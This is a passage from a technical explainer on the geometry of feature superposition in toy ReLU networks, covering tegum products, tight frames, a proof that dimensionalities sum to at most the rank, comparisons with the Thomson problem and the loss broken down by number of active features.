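Elhage and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment on the paper and published some of their replications alongside it. Three of these concern the geometry. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the paper's plot for uniform superposition. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced plots similar to those for feature dimensionality and reported that this took "very little fuss". Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute used very small models and got plots consistent with the general picture, which is weaker support for the specific fractions.

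The outside researchers wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the clusters. However, their comments do not give the proportion of features close to each line, so they do not show how tight the clusters were.

In a note added later, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the paper's authors, reported that features often formed cleaner shapes when more of them competed for space, especially at high sparsity. They called this competition "pressure". Longer training also seemed to help. They described the investigation as brief and said more work was needed to understand the effect.

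The effect of pressure may be related to the number of features the network leaves out. A network that stores 60 of 400 features has many others to fill any gap in a shape. As the data become sparser, the network stores more features and has fewer left over, unless the experimenter adds more. This would fit the observation that pressure matters most at high sparsity, although Henighan and Olah do not propose a mechanism.

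A cluster also shows only where training ended, which may not be the arrangement with the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues found that with two hidden dimensions, gradient descent had trouble moving between shapes and often stopped at a worse one. To get clean pentagons and digons, they trained each model several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. They found training much easier with even three hidden dimensions, so the problem may be less serious with 30.

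Network size may also matter. Guo and colleagues associate polytopes with models that have only a few hidden dimensions and a few active features. For much larger models, they predict the loss well by treating the stored vectors as nearly random directions. The 400-feature model lies between these extremes. At S = 0.8, an average input has 80 active features, but if the network stores 60 features as digons, only about 12 of those 60 are active.

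Elhage and colleagues wrote that the pattern seems in some ways "too elegant to be true" and that there is a good chance it is at least partly peculiar to the toy model. The replications cannot rule this out, because they used the same kind of model and data. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues note Elhage and colleagues' caution and add that an observed shape has to be interpreted together with the training objective and the feature distribution.

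## How configurations split into orthogonal subspaces

The 400-feature networks have no cluster at 3/5 because their triangular bipyramids split into a triangle and a digon at right angles. Larger configurations split in the same way. *Toy Models and Tegum Products* (Jermyn, 2022) describes feature vectors that divide into "disjoint subspaces with just a few vectors per subspace". The polytope with all these vectors as its corners is a tegum product.

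### The tegum product

The tegum product combines two polytopes, each centred on the origin, in a space whose dimension is the sum of theirs. If the polytopes have a and b dimensions, the first uses only the first a coordinates of the combined space and the second uses only the last b, so every corner of one is orthogonal to every corner of the other. The product is the convex hull of all these corners, meaning the smallest shape without dents that contains them. The two original polytopes are its factors, and repeating the step adds further factors. If the factors have p and q corners, the product has p + q corners in a + b dimensions.

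*Lattice-point generating functions for free sums of convex sets* (Beck, Jayawant and McAllister, 2012) calls the tegum product the free sum and mentions "direct sum" as an alternative. Some geometers call the resulting shape a fusil. The product of two polygons is a duopyramid, and the product of a polygon and a digon is a bipyramid.

The prism product, or Cartesian product, is a more familiar way to combine two polytopes than the tegum product. It pairs every point of one with every point of the other. For example, *Products of abstract polytopes* (2016) notes that an edge times a polygon is the prism over that polygon. Beck and colleagues state that the dual of a prism product is the tegum product of the duals. Duality exchanges corners and faces, so the triangular prism, with six corners and five faces, has a dual with five corners and six faces, the triangular bipyramid.

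Unlike a prism product, a tegum product keeps features from different factors orthogonal. Each corner of a prism product has coordinates in every factor's subspace, so it usually isn't orthogonal to the other corners. For example, a cube is a prism product of three line segments, and no two of its corners are orthogonal.

### Three examples in three dimensions

Suppose that a network stores the corners of a triangular bipyramid in this order:

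- W₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- W₂ = (0, 0, 1)
- W₃ = (−1/2, √3/2, 0)
- W₄ = (0, 0, −1)
- W₅ = (−1/2, −√3/2, 0)

Features 1, 3 and 5 form a triangle in the horizontal plane, and features 2 and 4 form a digon on the vertical axis. The Gram matrix does not make this obvious:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **3** | −1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
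| **4** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **5** | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Listing the triangle's features before the digon's gives:

| | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The matrix is now block-diagonal, meaning every nonzero entry lies in one of two square blocks along the diagonal. The first block is the Gram matrix of a triangle, and the second is that of a digon. The dimensionalities, in this order, are therefore 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/2, which sum to 3.

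The ReLU acts on each output separately, so the network behaves like two smaller networks running side by side. Suppose there is no bias and features 1 and 2 are active, with values 0.8 and 0.5. They belong to different factors, so the network reconstructs both exactly, and the ReLU sets the other three outputs to zero. If features 1 and 3 have those values instead, they interfere within the triangle, and their outputs fall to 0.55 and 0.1.

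An octahedron has its corners at (±1, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1). Beck and colleagues build it from a line segment and a "diamond", the square with corners at (±1, 0, 0) and (0, ±1, 0). The diamond is a tegum product of two segments, so the octahedron splits into three segments, or digons. Its Gram matrix has three 2 × 2 blocks. The equivalent shape in n dimensions is the cross polytope, with 2n corners. A network that fills 30 dimensions with digons has therefore formed a 30-dimensional cross polytope with 60 corners.

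The pentagonal bipyramid has five corners in the horizontal plane, at (1, 0, 0), (0.309, ±0.951, 0) and (−0.809, ±0.588, 0), and two more at (0, 0, ±1). Its Gram matrix has a 5 × 5 block for the pentagon and a 2 × 2 block for the digon. The dimensionalities sum to 5 × 2/5 + 2 × 1/2 = 3.

### Each feature keeps the value of its own factor

The same holds for any number of factors. Vectors outside a feature's own factor F add nothing to its denominator, so

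Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ∈F (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)².

A feature's fractional dimensionality is the same as it would be without the other factors of the tegum product, so it doesn't depend on whether one factor's vectors are longer than another's. It also stays the same when a factor rotates within its own subspace. For example, the triangle in the triangular bipyramid can turn about the vertical axis without changing any inner product.

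The d/p rule gives each of the p features in a tight d-dimensional factor a dimensionality of d/p, so together they contribute d to the sum of the dimensionalities. For example, a network with four tetrahedra, four triangles and ten digons uses 12 + 8 + 10 = 30 dimensions to store 16 + 12 + 20 = 48 features. The average dimensionality, D*, is 30/48 = 0.625, but no feature has that value. The 16 tetrahedron features have D = 3/4, the 12 triangle features have D = 2/3, and the 20 digon features have D = 1/2.

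A tight frame does not have to split into orthogonal subspaces. Cahill, Mixon and Strawn (2013) prove in *Connectivity and Irreducibility of Algebraic Varieties of Finite Unit Norm Tight Frames* that in a generic tight frame of unit vectors in d dimensions, any d of the vectors are linearly independent. A frame that splits and has more vectors than dimensions always contains d vectors that are linearly dependent. For instance, in a network made of ten tetrahedra in 30 dimensions, the four vectors of each tetrahedron add up to zero, so any set of 30 vectors that includes all four is dependent. Split frames are therefore rare among tight frames, and their regular appearance in trained networks needs a separate explanation.

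### Finding the factors in a trained network

Elhage and colleagues drew an interference graph for several of their networks, with an edge between any two features that are not orthogonal. Each connected component of this graph is a factor. A component consists of all the nodes that can be reached from a starting node by following edges, and repeating the search from an unused node finds the next component. The rank of a component's block in the Gram matrix is the number of dimensions it spans.

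In frame theory, the same graph is called the correlation network or frame graph. Cahill and colleagues cite the lemma that a frame splits into mutually orthogonal parts exactly when this graph is disconnected. If no edge joins two groups of vectors, every vector in one group is orthogonal to every vector in the other, so the two groups span orthogonal subspaces.

The interference graph's edges are different from the polytope's edges. An octahedron has 12 edges, each joining two orthogonal corners, while its interference graph has only three, one for each digon.

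Counting orthogonal pairs is not enough to find the factors. In a comment on Jermyn's post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave the example of eight vectors in a plane, spaced 45 degrees apart. Each vector is orthogonal to two others, but the graph is connected, so they form only one factor. The graph also distinguishes between two arrangements in which every feature has D = 1/2. Four vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees form one component, while two digons at right angles form two.

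Some networks trained on correlated features also contain many orthogonal vectors without an obvious split into orthogonal subspaces. When Elhage and colleagues trained a larger model on two sets of correlated features, the vectors within each set were nearly orthogonal, although the model as a whole was in superposition. The overlap must come mainly from features in different sets, so the sets are not factors. A smaller model with three hidden dimensions and two sets of three correlated features often learned an octahedron. Each of its three digons contained one feature from each set, so the correlated features were in separate factors.

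### When small inner products blur the graph

In a trained network, inner products that should be zero are usually small but nonzero. If every nonzero value counts as an edge, the graph may have only one component. Dimensionality is much less sensitive to these errors because it squares the inner products. Suppose a network has 30 digons, and vectors from different digons have an inner product of 0.01 instead of 0. The graph would join all 60 features, but the 58 vectors outside a feature's digon would add only 58 × 0.0001 = 0.0058 to the denominator of its dimensionality D, lowering D from 0.5 to about 0.499. The features would still look like digons on a scatter plot.

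The usual remedy is to ignore edges below some threshold. It makes sense to discard features whose vectors have nearly zero length before dividing each remaining inner product by the lengths of its two vectors to get a cosine. Otherwise, the discarded features could add edges that pass the threshold, since even a tiny vector can have a large cosine with the vector of a stored feature.

The shapes limit how high the threshold can be. All the cosines in a tetrahedron are −1/3, so a threshold above 1/3 breaks it into four isolated points. Any threshold below 1/3 leaves all five reported shapes connected, including the square antiprism, which loses its weakest edges but keeps enough others. This leaves a wide range of usable thresholds if the unwanted cosines are around 0.01, but a narrow one if they reach 0.2 or 0.3.

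Two checks help show whether a threshold is reasonable. The components should stay the same over a range of thresholds, and their dimensions should sum to at most m. For example, a threshold that broke ten tetrahedra into isolated points would give 40 one-dimensional components in a 30-dimensional space, where at most 30 can be mutually orthogonal.

Mathematicians who search for low-energy arrangements of points face a similar problem. Ballinger, Blekherman and colleagues (2008), in *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres*, warn that two inner products may look equal in a computer's output but differ by a tiny amount. When they need more precision, they refine the result of gradient descent with Newton's method, in some cases to hundreds of decimal places. Such precision is harder to reach for a network trained on random samples, because its loss is only an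 estimate.

### The comparison with charges on a sphere

Elhage and colleagues connected these splits to the Thomson problem. Suppose the network stores a fixed number of features as vectors of length 1, drops the rest, and has no bias. If only one feature is active at a time, minimising the loss means spreading points over a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible. The features then behave somewhat like electric charges, but with an unusual energy function in which two features repel each other only when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees.

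The table lists solutions to the original problem, with ordinary charges on a sphere in three dimensions.

| Charges | Solution | Factors | Dimensionalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Digon | Digon | 1/2 |
| 3 | Triangle | Triangle | 2/3 |
| 4 | Tetrahedron | Tetrahedron | 3/4 |
| 5 | Triangular bipyramid | Triangle, digon | 2/3, 1/2 |
| 6 | Octahedron | Three digons | 1/2 |
| 7 | Pentagonal bipyramid | Pentagon, digon | 2/5, 1/2 |
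| 8 | Square antiprism | Square antiprism | About 3/8 |

The last column contains exactly the five nonzero values found in trained networks. In 2022, the solutions for seven and eight charges relied on numerical searches. *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere* (Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) has since proved the eight-charge case, with main ideas from the AI model GPT-6 Astra, and cites other recent work that settles the seven-charge case. The paper's equation for the antiprism's height gives h² ≈ 0.314 for ordinary charges, slightly less than the 1/3 needed for a tight frame. The antiprism's dimensionality is therefore about 0.374 instead of exactly 3/8.

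Elhage and colleagues had observed the clusters, the disconnected graphs, and the pairs of values that appear in place of a single line at 3/5 or 3/7. They explained the pairs by noting that many solutions in three dimensions are tegum products, so each feature takes the dimensionality of its factor. They conjectured that solutions in higher dimensions may often be tegum products of one-, two- and three-dimensional solutions. This would explain why shapes from a three-dimensional problem appear in a 30-dimensional network, but Elhage and colleagues did not prove the conjecture or find the best arrangement in 30 dimensions.

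The three-dimensional cases provide little evidence for this conjecture. Only the solutions for five, six and seven charges split. A three-dimensional configuration can only split into a line and a plane or into three lines, and larger numbers of charges do not fit well into either pattern. The solutions for eight, nine, ten and twelve charges all have a single factor.

Whether a solution splits also depends on the energy function. Kryvonos and colleagues cite Schwartz's result on five points whose energy falls off as a power of the distance. The triangular bipyramid is the best arrangement up to a power of about 15. Just beyond that, the best is a square-based pyramid, which has only one factor. Since the network's energy function differs from that of real charges, the best solution for charges may not be the best for features.

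Numerical searches in higher dimensions give the conjecture some support. Ballinger and colleagues looked for the best arrangements of up to 64 points in up to 32 dimensions, using a natural extension of electrostatic energy. For nine points in four dimensions, they found a pentagon and two digons, mutually orthogonal. Their search converged to this arrangement unusually slowly because small movements of the pentagon's corners out of their plane barely change the energy. A search that stopped early could leave small inner products between the factors, similar to those that blur the graph of a trained network.

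The result for ten points in four dimensions is less clear. Two orthogonal pentagons tie with an arrangement called the Petersen code, in which every inner product between different points is either −2/3 or 1/6. Neither value is zero, so the code has a single four-dimensional factor. Like the pentagons, it has D = 2/5 for every feature, so a cluster at 2/5 does not by itself prove that a network contains pentagons. The interference graph would distinguish them, because it has two components of five features for the pentagons and one component of ten for the code. With no bias and one active feature of value t, the code's squared error is about 0.17t², slightly less than the pentagons' 0.19t². If the network prefers pentagons, the reason must involve more than its error on single features.

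Other results count against the conjecture. For 2n + 2 points in n dimensions, with n ≥ 6, the best arrangement Ballinger and colleagues found is a simplex and its mirror image through the origin. No two of its points are orthogonal, so in 30 dimensions it would be a single factor with 62 points. However, a network can leave features out, whereas the Thomson problem fixes the number of points. The network can store 60 features as digons and drop the other two, even if 62 charges would not split.

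## What full use of the hidden dimensions implies

If a network fills 30 dimensions with ten tetrahedra, its 40 stored features each have D = 3/4, and their dimensionalities add up to 30. Thirty digons (60 × 1/2) and fifteen pentagons (75 × 2/5) give the same total. The sum cannot exceed the number of dimensions that the feature vectors span, and it reaches that limit only if the vectors form tight frames in mutually orthogonal subspaces. Scherlis and colleagues proved both statements in 2022. A network that makes full use of its 30 dimensions in this sense is therefore a tegum product of tight frames, with as few as one factor or as many as thirty.

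### Why the sum cannot exceed the rank

The proof uses the eigenvectors of the frame operator F = WWᵀ. An eigenvector is a nonzero vector u that the matrix only rescales, so that Fu = λu, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. Because F is symmetric, it has mutually orthogonal eigenvectors u₁, …, uᵣ of length 1 that span the same space as the feature vectors. The dimension of this space, r, is the rank of W and is at most m. Each eigenvalue λₖ is the coverage of the direction uₖ, so it is positive.

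Take one nonzero feature vector Wᵢ and let aₖ = uₖ·Wᵢ be its coordinates along these directions.

1. Write Dᵢ in these coordinates. The squared length of Wᵢ is Σₖ aₖ², and the coverage of its direction is Σₖ λₖaₖ² divided by Σₖ aₖ². Hence Dᵢ = (Σₖ aₖ²)² / Σₖ λₖaₖ².
2. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (p·q)² ≤ ‖p‖²‖q‖², to the vectors with entries pₖ = √λₖ aₖ and qₖ = aₖ/√λₖ. Their inner product is Σₖ aₖ², so (Σₖ aₖ²)² ≤ (Σₖ λₖaₖ²)(Σₖ aₖ²/λₖ). Dividing both sides by Σₖ λₖaₖ² gives Dᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ = Σₖ aₖ²/λₖ. This quantity is called the leverage score of feature i.
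3. Add up the leverage scores of all the features. For a fixed direction uₖ, the squares (uₖ·Wᵢ)² add up to the coverage λₖ, and dividing by λₖ gives 1. There are r directions, so the leverage scores add up to exactly r.

Therefore Σᵢ Dᵢ ≤ Σᵢ ℓᵢ = r ≤ m. Features with zero vectors add nothing to either sum.

Ivanov and colleagues give this version of the proof. Scherlis and colleagues applied the same inequality to a rescaled Gram matrix and proposed the leverage score as an alternative definition of capacity. They suspected, but did not check, that it measures how well the best linear readout of the hidden vector recovers a feature. The standard regression formula confirms this for uncorrelated features with equal variance, where the best linear readout explains a share ℓᵢ of feature i's variance. Dᵢ is the share explained by a readout along the feature's own vector, so it cannot exceed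 ℓᵢ.

### When the sum reaches the rank

Equality holds in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality only if p and q are parallel. That requires a single constant c such that λₖaₖ = c·aₖ for every k, so all the directions in which Wᵢ has a nonzero coordinate must share one eigenvalue, and FWᵢ = cWᵢ. No feature's dimensionality can exceed its leverage score, so the dimensionalities and the leverage scores have the same sum only if Dᵢ = ℓᵢ for every feature. The dimensionalities therefore add up to the rank exactly when every nonzero feature vector is an eigenvector of F.

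Two unit vectors at 60 degrees to each other fail this test. The frame operator has eigenvalue 3/2 along the line halfway between them and 1/2 at right angles to that line. Neither feature vector is an eigenvector. Each has D = 4/5, so the total is 1.6 instead of 2.

If every feature vector is an eigenvector, the split into groups follows. Suppose that Wᵢ and Wⱼ have eigenvalues λᵢ and λⱼ. Because F is symmetric,

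λᵢ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) = (FWᵢ)·Wⱼ = Wᵢ·(FWⱼ) = λⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ).

If two features have different eigenvalues, their inner product must be zero. Groups of features that share an eigenvalue therefore span mutually orthogonal subspaces.

Each group is also a tight frame. Let v be any vector in the span of the group with eigenvalue λ. Then Fv = λv, and Fv is also the sum of (Wⱼ·v)Wⱼ over all features. Features outside the group add nothing to this sum because they are orthogonal to v, so the group's own frame operator multiplies every vector in its span by λ. This is the definition of a tight frame with constant A = λ.

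The converse also holds. In a collection of tight frames in mutually orthogonal subspaces, every feature vector is an eigenvector, so Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖²/λ and a group that spans d dimensions adds exactly d to the total. The vectors in a group can have different lengths. For example, a digon with lengths 1 and 1/2 has dimensionalities 4/5 and 1/5, which add up to 1.

### A triangle and a digon

The triangular bipyramid is a simple check. With its triangle in the horizontal plane and its digon on the vertical axis, the frame operator is diagonal, with entries 3/2, 3/2 and 2. It multiplies each of the triangle's vectors by 3/2 and each of the digon's by 2, so all five are eigenvectors. The reciprocals of the eigenvalues, 2/3 and 1/2, are the dimensionalities given earlier. Over the five features, they add up to 3, the rank of W.

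Ivanov and colleagues use the same shape as their main example, labelling the triangle's corners rock, paper and scissors and the digon's heads and tails. They work with the frame operator because reordering the features leaves it unchanged but permutes the rows and columns of the Gram matrix. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. In this example the Gram matrix has eigenvalues 3/2, 3/2 and 2, plus two zeros for the input directions that W maps to zero, one from the triangle and one from the digon.

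Tilting the digon by 10 degrees towards one of the triangle's corners lowers that corner's dimensionality from 0.667 to 0.641, those of the other two corners to 0.660, and those of the digon's features from 0.5 to 0.489. The total is 2.94, only 2 per cent below the maximum, although some inner products between the two shapes are now as large as 0.17. Groups can therefore overlap a fair amount even when the total is only slightly below m.

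### Block-semi-orthogonal matrices

Scherlis and colleagues call a matrix "efficient" if its dimensionalities add up to the number of hidden dimensions. A semi-orthogonal matrix has rows that have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, so its columns form a tight frame with A = 1. They prove that every efficient W consists of blocks along the diagonal, each a multiple of a semi-orthogonal matrix, up to a rotation of the hidden space and a reordering of the features. The triangular bipyramid has one block with two rows and three columns and another with one row and two columns.

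They also proved that for any list of numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to a block's number of dimensions, some semi-orthogonal matrix has exactly those dimensionalities. *Optimization and the Topology of Spaces of Parseval Frames* (Caine, Needham and Shonkwiler, 2025) derives an equivalent condition from the Schur–Horn theorem, a classical result about the possible diagonals of a symmetric matrix with given eigenvalues.

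Three vectors in a plane show this freedom. For any a between 0 and 1, the vectors

(√a, 0), (−√((1 − a)/2), √(1/2)) and (−√((1 − a)/2), −√(1/2))

form a tight frame with A = 1. Their dimensionalities are a, 1 − a/2 and 1 − a/2, which always add up to 2. At a = 2/3 the vectors form an equilateral triangle. As a increases, the first vector becomes longer and more nearly orthogonal to the other two, and at a = 1 it has a dimension to itself while the others form a digon. Halfway through this change, at a = 5/6, the dimensionalities are 0.83, 0.58 and 0.58, and none of these is near a reported cluster. Full use of the dimensions therefore does not select particular fractions.

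Within each block, the dimensionalities must add up to a whole number, and the squared lengths must be proportional to the dimensionalities. Lengths in different blocks are independent.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues credit Ivanov and colleagues with showing that dimensionality is optimal for a tegum product of tight frames. Scherlis and colleagues had already proved this in both directions, using the term "tegum product". The spectral theory of 2026 adds a way to analyse networks that come close to the limit without reaching it. For each feature, Ivanov and colleagues calculate the fraction of its squared length that lies in each eigenspace of F. They call a feature localised if its squared length is all in one eigenspace and delocalised if its squared length is spread over many. They also measured how close trained networks come to the limit.

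### The sweep of 3,200 networks

Ivanov and colleagues used Elhage and colleagues' model and loss, with 1,024 equally important features. They trained networks at 32 widths, from 16 to 512 hidden dimensions, and 50 sparsities, from 0 to 0.99. Two random seeds for each combination gave 3,200 runs and about 3.3 million features in total.

They report that the dimensionalities added up to approximately m across the sweep. At high sparsity, the ratio of the total to m fell "slightly below 1". W had full rank at every sparsity, so unused dimensions cannot account for the shortfall. It must come from features that spread over several eigenspaces. The proof of the bound shows how much each feature contributes. If σᵢ = 1 − Dᵢ/ℓᵢ is the fraction by which a feature falls short of its leverage score, then in a network of full rank

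m − Σᵢ Dᵢ = Σᵢ ℓᵢσᵢ.

This limits the number of dimensions that badly placed features can take up. If the total is at least (1 − ε)m, features with σᵢ ≥ τ have at most a share ε/τ of the total leverage. For example, in a 30-dimensional network with a total 1 per cent below the maximum, features that fall short by half or more can have at most 2 per cent of the leverage, or 0.6 of a dimension. Features that fall short by 5 per cent or more could have up to 20 per cent, or six dimensions.

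The bound concerns leverage rather than the number of features. If a network stores 60 of 400 features, the other 340 have vectors near zero and so little leverage that their directions barely affect the total. Ivanov and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this at high sparsity, where a few features were strongly delocalised but held only a small share of the leverage.

They also tested the prediction that Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖²/λ. Within each group, plotting dimensionality against squared length should give a straight line with slope 1/λ. The lines fitted better at low sparsity, and features in very sparse data were more diffuse. This test is more direct than checking the total because it checks each group.

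Exact eigenspaces are too strict a standard for trained weights. If training noise splits a triangle's repeated eigenvalue of 3/2 into 1.49 and 1.51, its vectors are no longer all eigenvectors, although the triangle has barely changed. Ivanov and colleagues therefore allow a feature to occupy a narrow band of eigenvalues. They prove that if a feature's squared length lies in eigenspaces with eigenvalues between λ⁻ and λ⁺, then

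σᵢ ≤ ((λ⁺ − λ⁻)/(λ⁺ + λ⁻))².

For the slightly uneven triangle, this is less than 0.00005.

### How much a total close to the maximum shows

The same inequality makes the total a weak test of whether features form separate groups. The eigenvalues of a unit triangle and a unit digon are 3/2 and 2, for which the right-hand side is 1/49. If all of a network's eigenvalues lay between these two values, its dimensionalities would add up to at least 98 per cent of m however its features were spread between the eigenspaces. One has to examine the eigenvectors or the Gram matrix to establish that the groups exist.

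Random vectors provide a baseline. The squared inner product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m, so each of n random features has a dimensionality of about m/(m + n − 1), and the total is a fraction n/(m + n − 1) of the maximum. For 1,024 features in 512 dimensions this is 67 per cent, well below what Ivanov and colleagues describe. In 16 dimensions it is 98.6 per cent, so a network that gave all 1,024 features random directions and equal lengths would come close to the maximum without any geometric structure. With only 32 features in those 16 dimensions, random directions would give 68 per cent, and a total near the maximum would be much stronger evidence of structure.

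With dense data, the features also use all the hidden dimensions without forming small groups. The frame operator is then close to the identity, and every vector is an eigenvector of the identity, so the dimensionalities add up to m even though the 1,024 features overlap in no particular pattern. By the earlier rough estimate, the dense plateau ends near S = 0.43. If the 50 sparsities are evenly spaced, 22 of them lie below that value and only five lie above 0.9. Most of the sweep therefore provides little evidence about the very sparse data in which pentagons and antiprisms should appear.

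There is also no general reason for training to reach the maximum exactly. Scherlis and colleagues argue that training should reach it if giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss. This condition holds in their model, which has quadratic activations and a loss that can be written in terms of the features' capacities and squared lengths. In the ReLU model, the loss also depends on the signs of the inner products, so the argument does not carry over directly.

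The square antiprism is a counterexample in a simplified version of the ReLU model. Suppose that its eight vectors have length 1, the bias is zero and a single feature is active with value t. The tight antiprism, with h² = 1/3, has a squared error of 0.260t². A slightly flatter one, with h² ≈ 0.308, has the lowest error of any square antiprism, 0.255t², but its dimensionalities add up to 2.992 instead of the available 3. Trained networks can also adjust their biases and vector lengths, so their best antiprism may have a different height, but the loss does not require it to be tight.

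### Why thirty digons do not stand out

Even a network that reached the maximum exactly would not have to contain small groups. For factors with vectors of length 1, the eigenvalue is p/d:

| Factor | Eigenvalue of F | D |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Digon | 2 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism, if tight | 8/3 | 3/8 |

Copies of the same shape share an eigenvalue, so sorting by eigenvalue does not separate them. The network described earlier, with four tetrahedra, four triangles and ten digons, has 18 factors, but its frame operator has only three eigenspaces, with 12, 8 and 10 dimensions. The theorem guarantees that every tetrahedron is orthogonal to every digon, but not that the tetrahedra are orthogonal to each other.

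A network of thirty digons is the extreme case. Its frame operator is 2I, so all 30 dimensions form a single eigenspace. Any other tight frame of 60 unit vectors in 30 dimensions has the same frame operator and also gives every feature D = 1/2.

Four vectors in a plane show how much these arrangements can differ. Two lie at 0 and 90 degrees, and the other two at θ and θ + 90 degrees. Each pair consists of perpendicular unit vectors and has frame operator I, so the four together have frame operator 2I for any θ. The table gives the squared error, averaged over the four features, when one feature is active with value t and the bias is zero.

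| θ | Directions of the four vectors | D of each feature | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0°, 90°, 0°, 90° | 1/2 | t² |
| 45° | 0°, 90°, 45°, 135° | 1/2 | 0.75t² |
| 90° | 0°, 90°, 90°, 180° | 1/2 | 0.5t² |
| 135° | 0°, 90°, 135°, 225° | 1/2 | 0.25t² |
| 180° | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 1/2 | 0 |

At 0 degrees, two pairs of features have identical vectors, so the network cannot distinguish the two features in each pair. At 180 degrees, the vectors form two digons. The dimensionalities and the frame operator are the same at every angle.

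Similar paths exist in 30 dimensions. Caine and colleagues describe a proof by Cahill, Mixon and Strawn that the space of equal-length Parseval frames (tight frames scaled so that A = 1) is connected. One can therefore gradually turn thirty digons into any other tight frame of 60 unit vectors while keeping every feature's dimensionality constant.

Caine and colleagues also define an energy that is zero only for Parseval frames with chosen vector lengths. They prove that gradient descent on this energy, in the limit of very small steps, reaches such a frame from almost any starting matrix. The proof requires the chosen squared lengths to be rational and such a frame to exist. Gradient descent on a loss that rewarded only tightness and equal lengths would therefore not need to produce digons to succeed. Since frames that split are rare among tight frames, the digons in trained networks must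 come from something else in the loss.

Ivanov and colleagues say their result completely describes the geometries in the toy model, although tightness alone does not identify a shape. To identify one, they compare the eigenspaces of a group's Gram matrix with those that a known shape's symmetries would produce. In a tight frame, the Gram matrix is λ times the projection onto its nonzero eigenspace, so this comparison uses all the information in the matrix. The comparison can classify a shape after training, but it does not predict which shape training will produce.

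A single large group can also use every dimension. If all 400 features formed one tight frame of equal-length vectors in 30 dimensions, each would have D = 30/400 = 0.075 and the total would again be 30, but none of the observed fractions would appear. Such arrangements do occur. Scherlis and colleagues' networks with quadratic activations put all their partly represented features into one large block.

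The missing cluster at 3/5 shows the same limit on a smaller scale. The umbrella arrangement of five vectors uses all three dimensions, just as the triangular bipyramid does. Its disadvantage is positive interference, but the frame operator WWᵀ does not reflect the signs of inner products, because reversing any feature vector leaves it unchanged.

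## Why training favours small orthogonal groups

A digon and two features with identical vectors have the same frame operator but very different losses. The ReLU causes this difference, which is easiest to see on inputs with one active feature.

### The loss by number of active features

Elhage and colleagues sort the inputs by how many features are active. Any particular set of k active features occurs with probability (1 − S)ᵏSⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the expected loss is

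L = SⁿL₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + (1 − S)²Sⁿ⁻²L₂ + … + (1 − S)ⁿLₙ,

where Lₖ adds up the mean squared errors for all possible sets of k active features.

L₀ is the error on an empty input. Each output is then ReLU(bᵢ) but should be zero, so L₀ = Σᵢ ReLU(bᵢ)². Only positive biases add to this term.

The one-active-feature loss is

L₁ = Σᵢ ∫ (x − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ))² dx + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ∫ ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ)x + bⱼ)² dx,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The first sum measures how well the network reconstructs the active feature. The second measures the false signal that this feature produces in the outputs of all the others.

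Suppose that the network stores p features as vectors of length 1, drops the rest, and has no bias. The stored features then add nothing to the first sum, and each dropped feature adds 1/3, the average of x². The loss becomes

L₁ = (n − p)/3 + (1/3) Σᵢ≠ⱼ max(0, Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

Only positive inner products appear in the last sum because the ReLU removes the negative ones. In a linear model, negative inner products would increase the loss as much as positive ones of the same size.

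How much L₁ matters depends on how many features interfere with one another. With 60 stored features at S = 0.9, six are active on average, and exactly one is active on only about 1.2 per cent of inputs. If all 60 interfered, one could infer little about the total loss from L₁. But if they form 30 digons, the loss is a sum of 30 separate losses, and one can expand each in the same way. In each digon, exactly one feature is active on 18 per cent of inputs, and both are active on 1 per cent. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that sparse interference graphs make the one-active-feature loss more important by reducing the chance that several interferences add up. The argument from L₁ is therefore slightly circular, and it explains why a network stays split into small groups better than it explains how the network split.

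### Vectors with no positive inner products

The interference part of L₁ is zero if no two feature vectors have a positive inner product. This condition alone forces large sets of vectors into orthogonal groups.

Suppose three vectors point from the centre of a horizontal equilateral triangle to its corners, and we add a fourth vector in three dimensions. If the new vector leans away from the vertical, its horizontal part points within 60 degrees of one of the corners, and its inner product with that corner's vector is positive. To avoid a positive inner product, the new vector must be exactly vertical, and so orthogonal to the other three.

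The same reasoning works for any group whose vectors satisfy v₁W₁ + v₂W₂ + … = 0 with every weight vᵢ positive. The inner product of this sum with any outside vector u is zero. If u has no positive inner product with any vector in the group, each term of the expanded inner product is zero or negative. Since the terms add up to zero, each must be zero, so u is orthogonal to the whole group.

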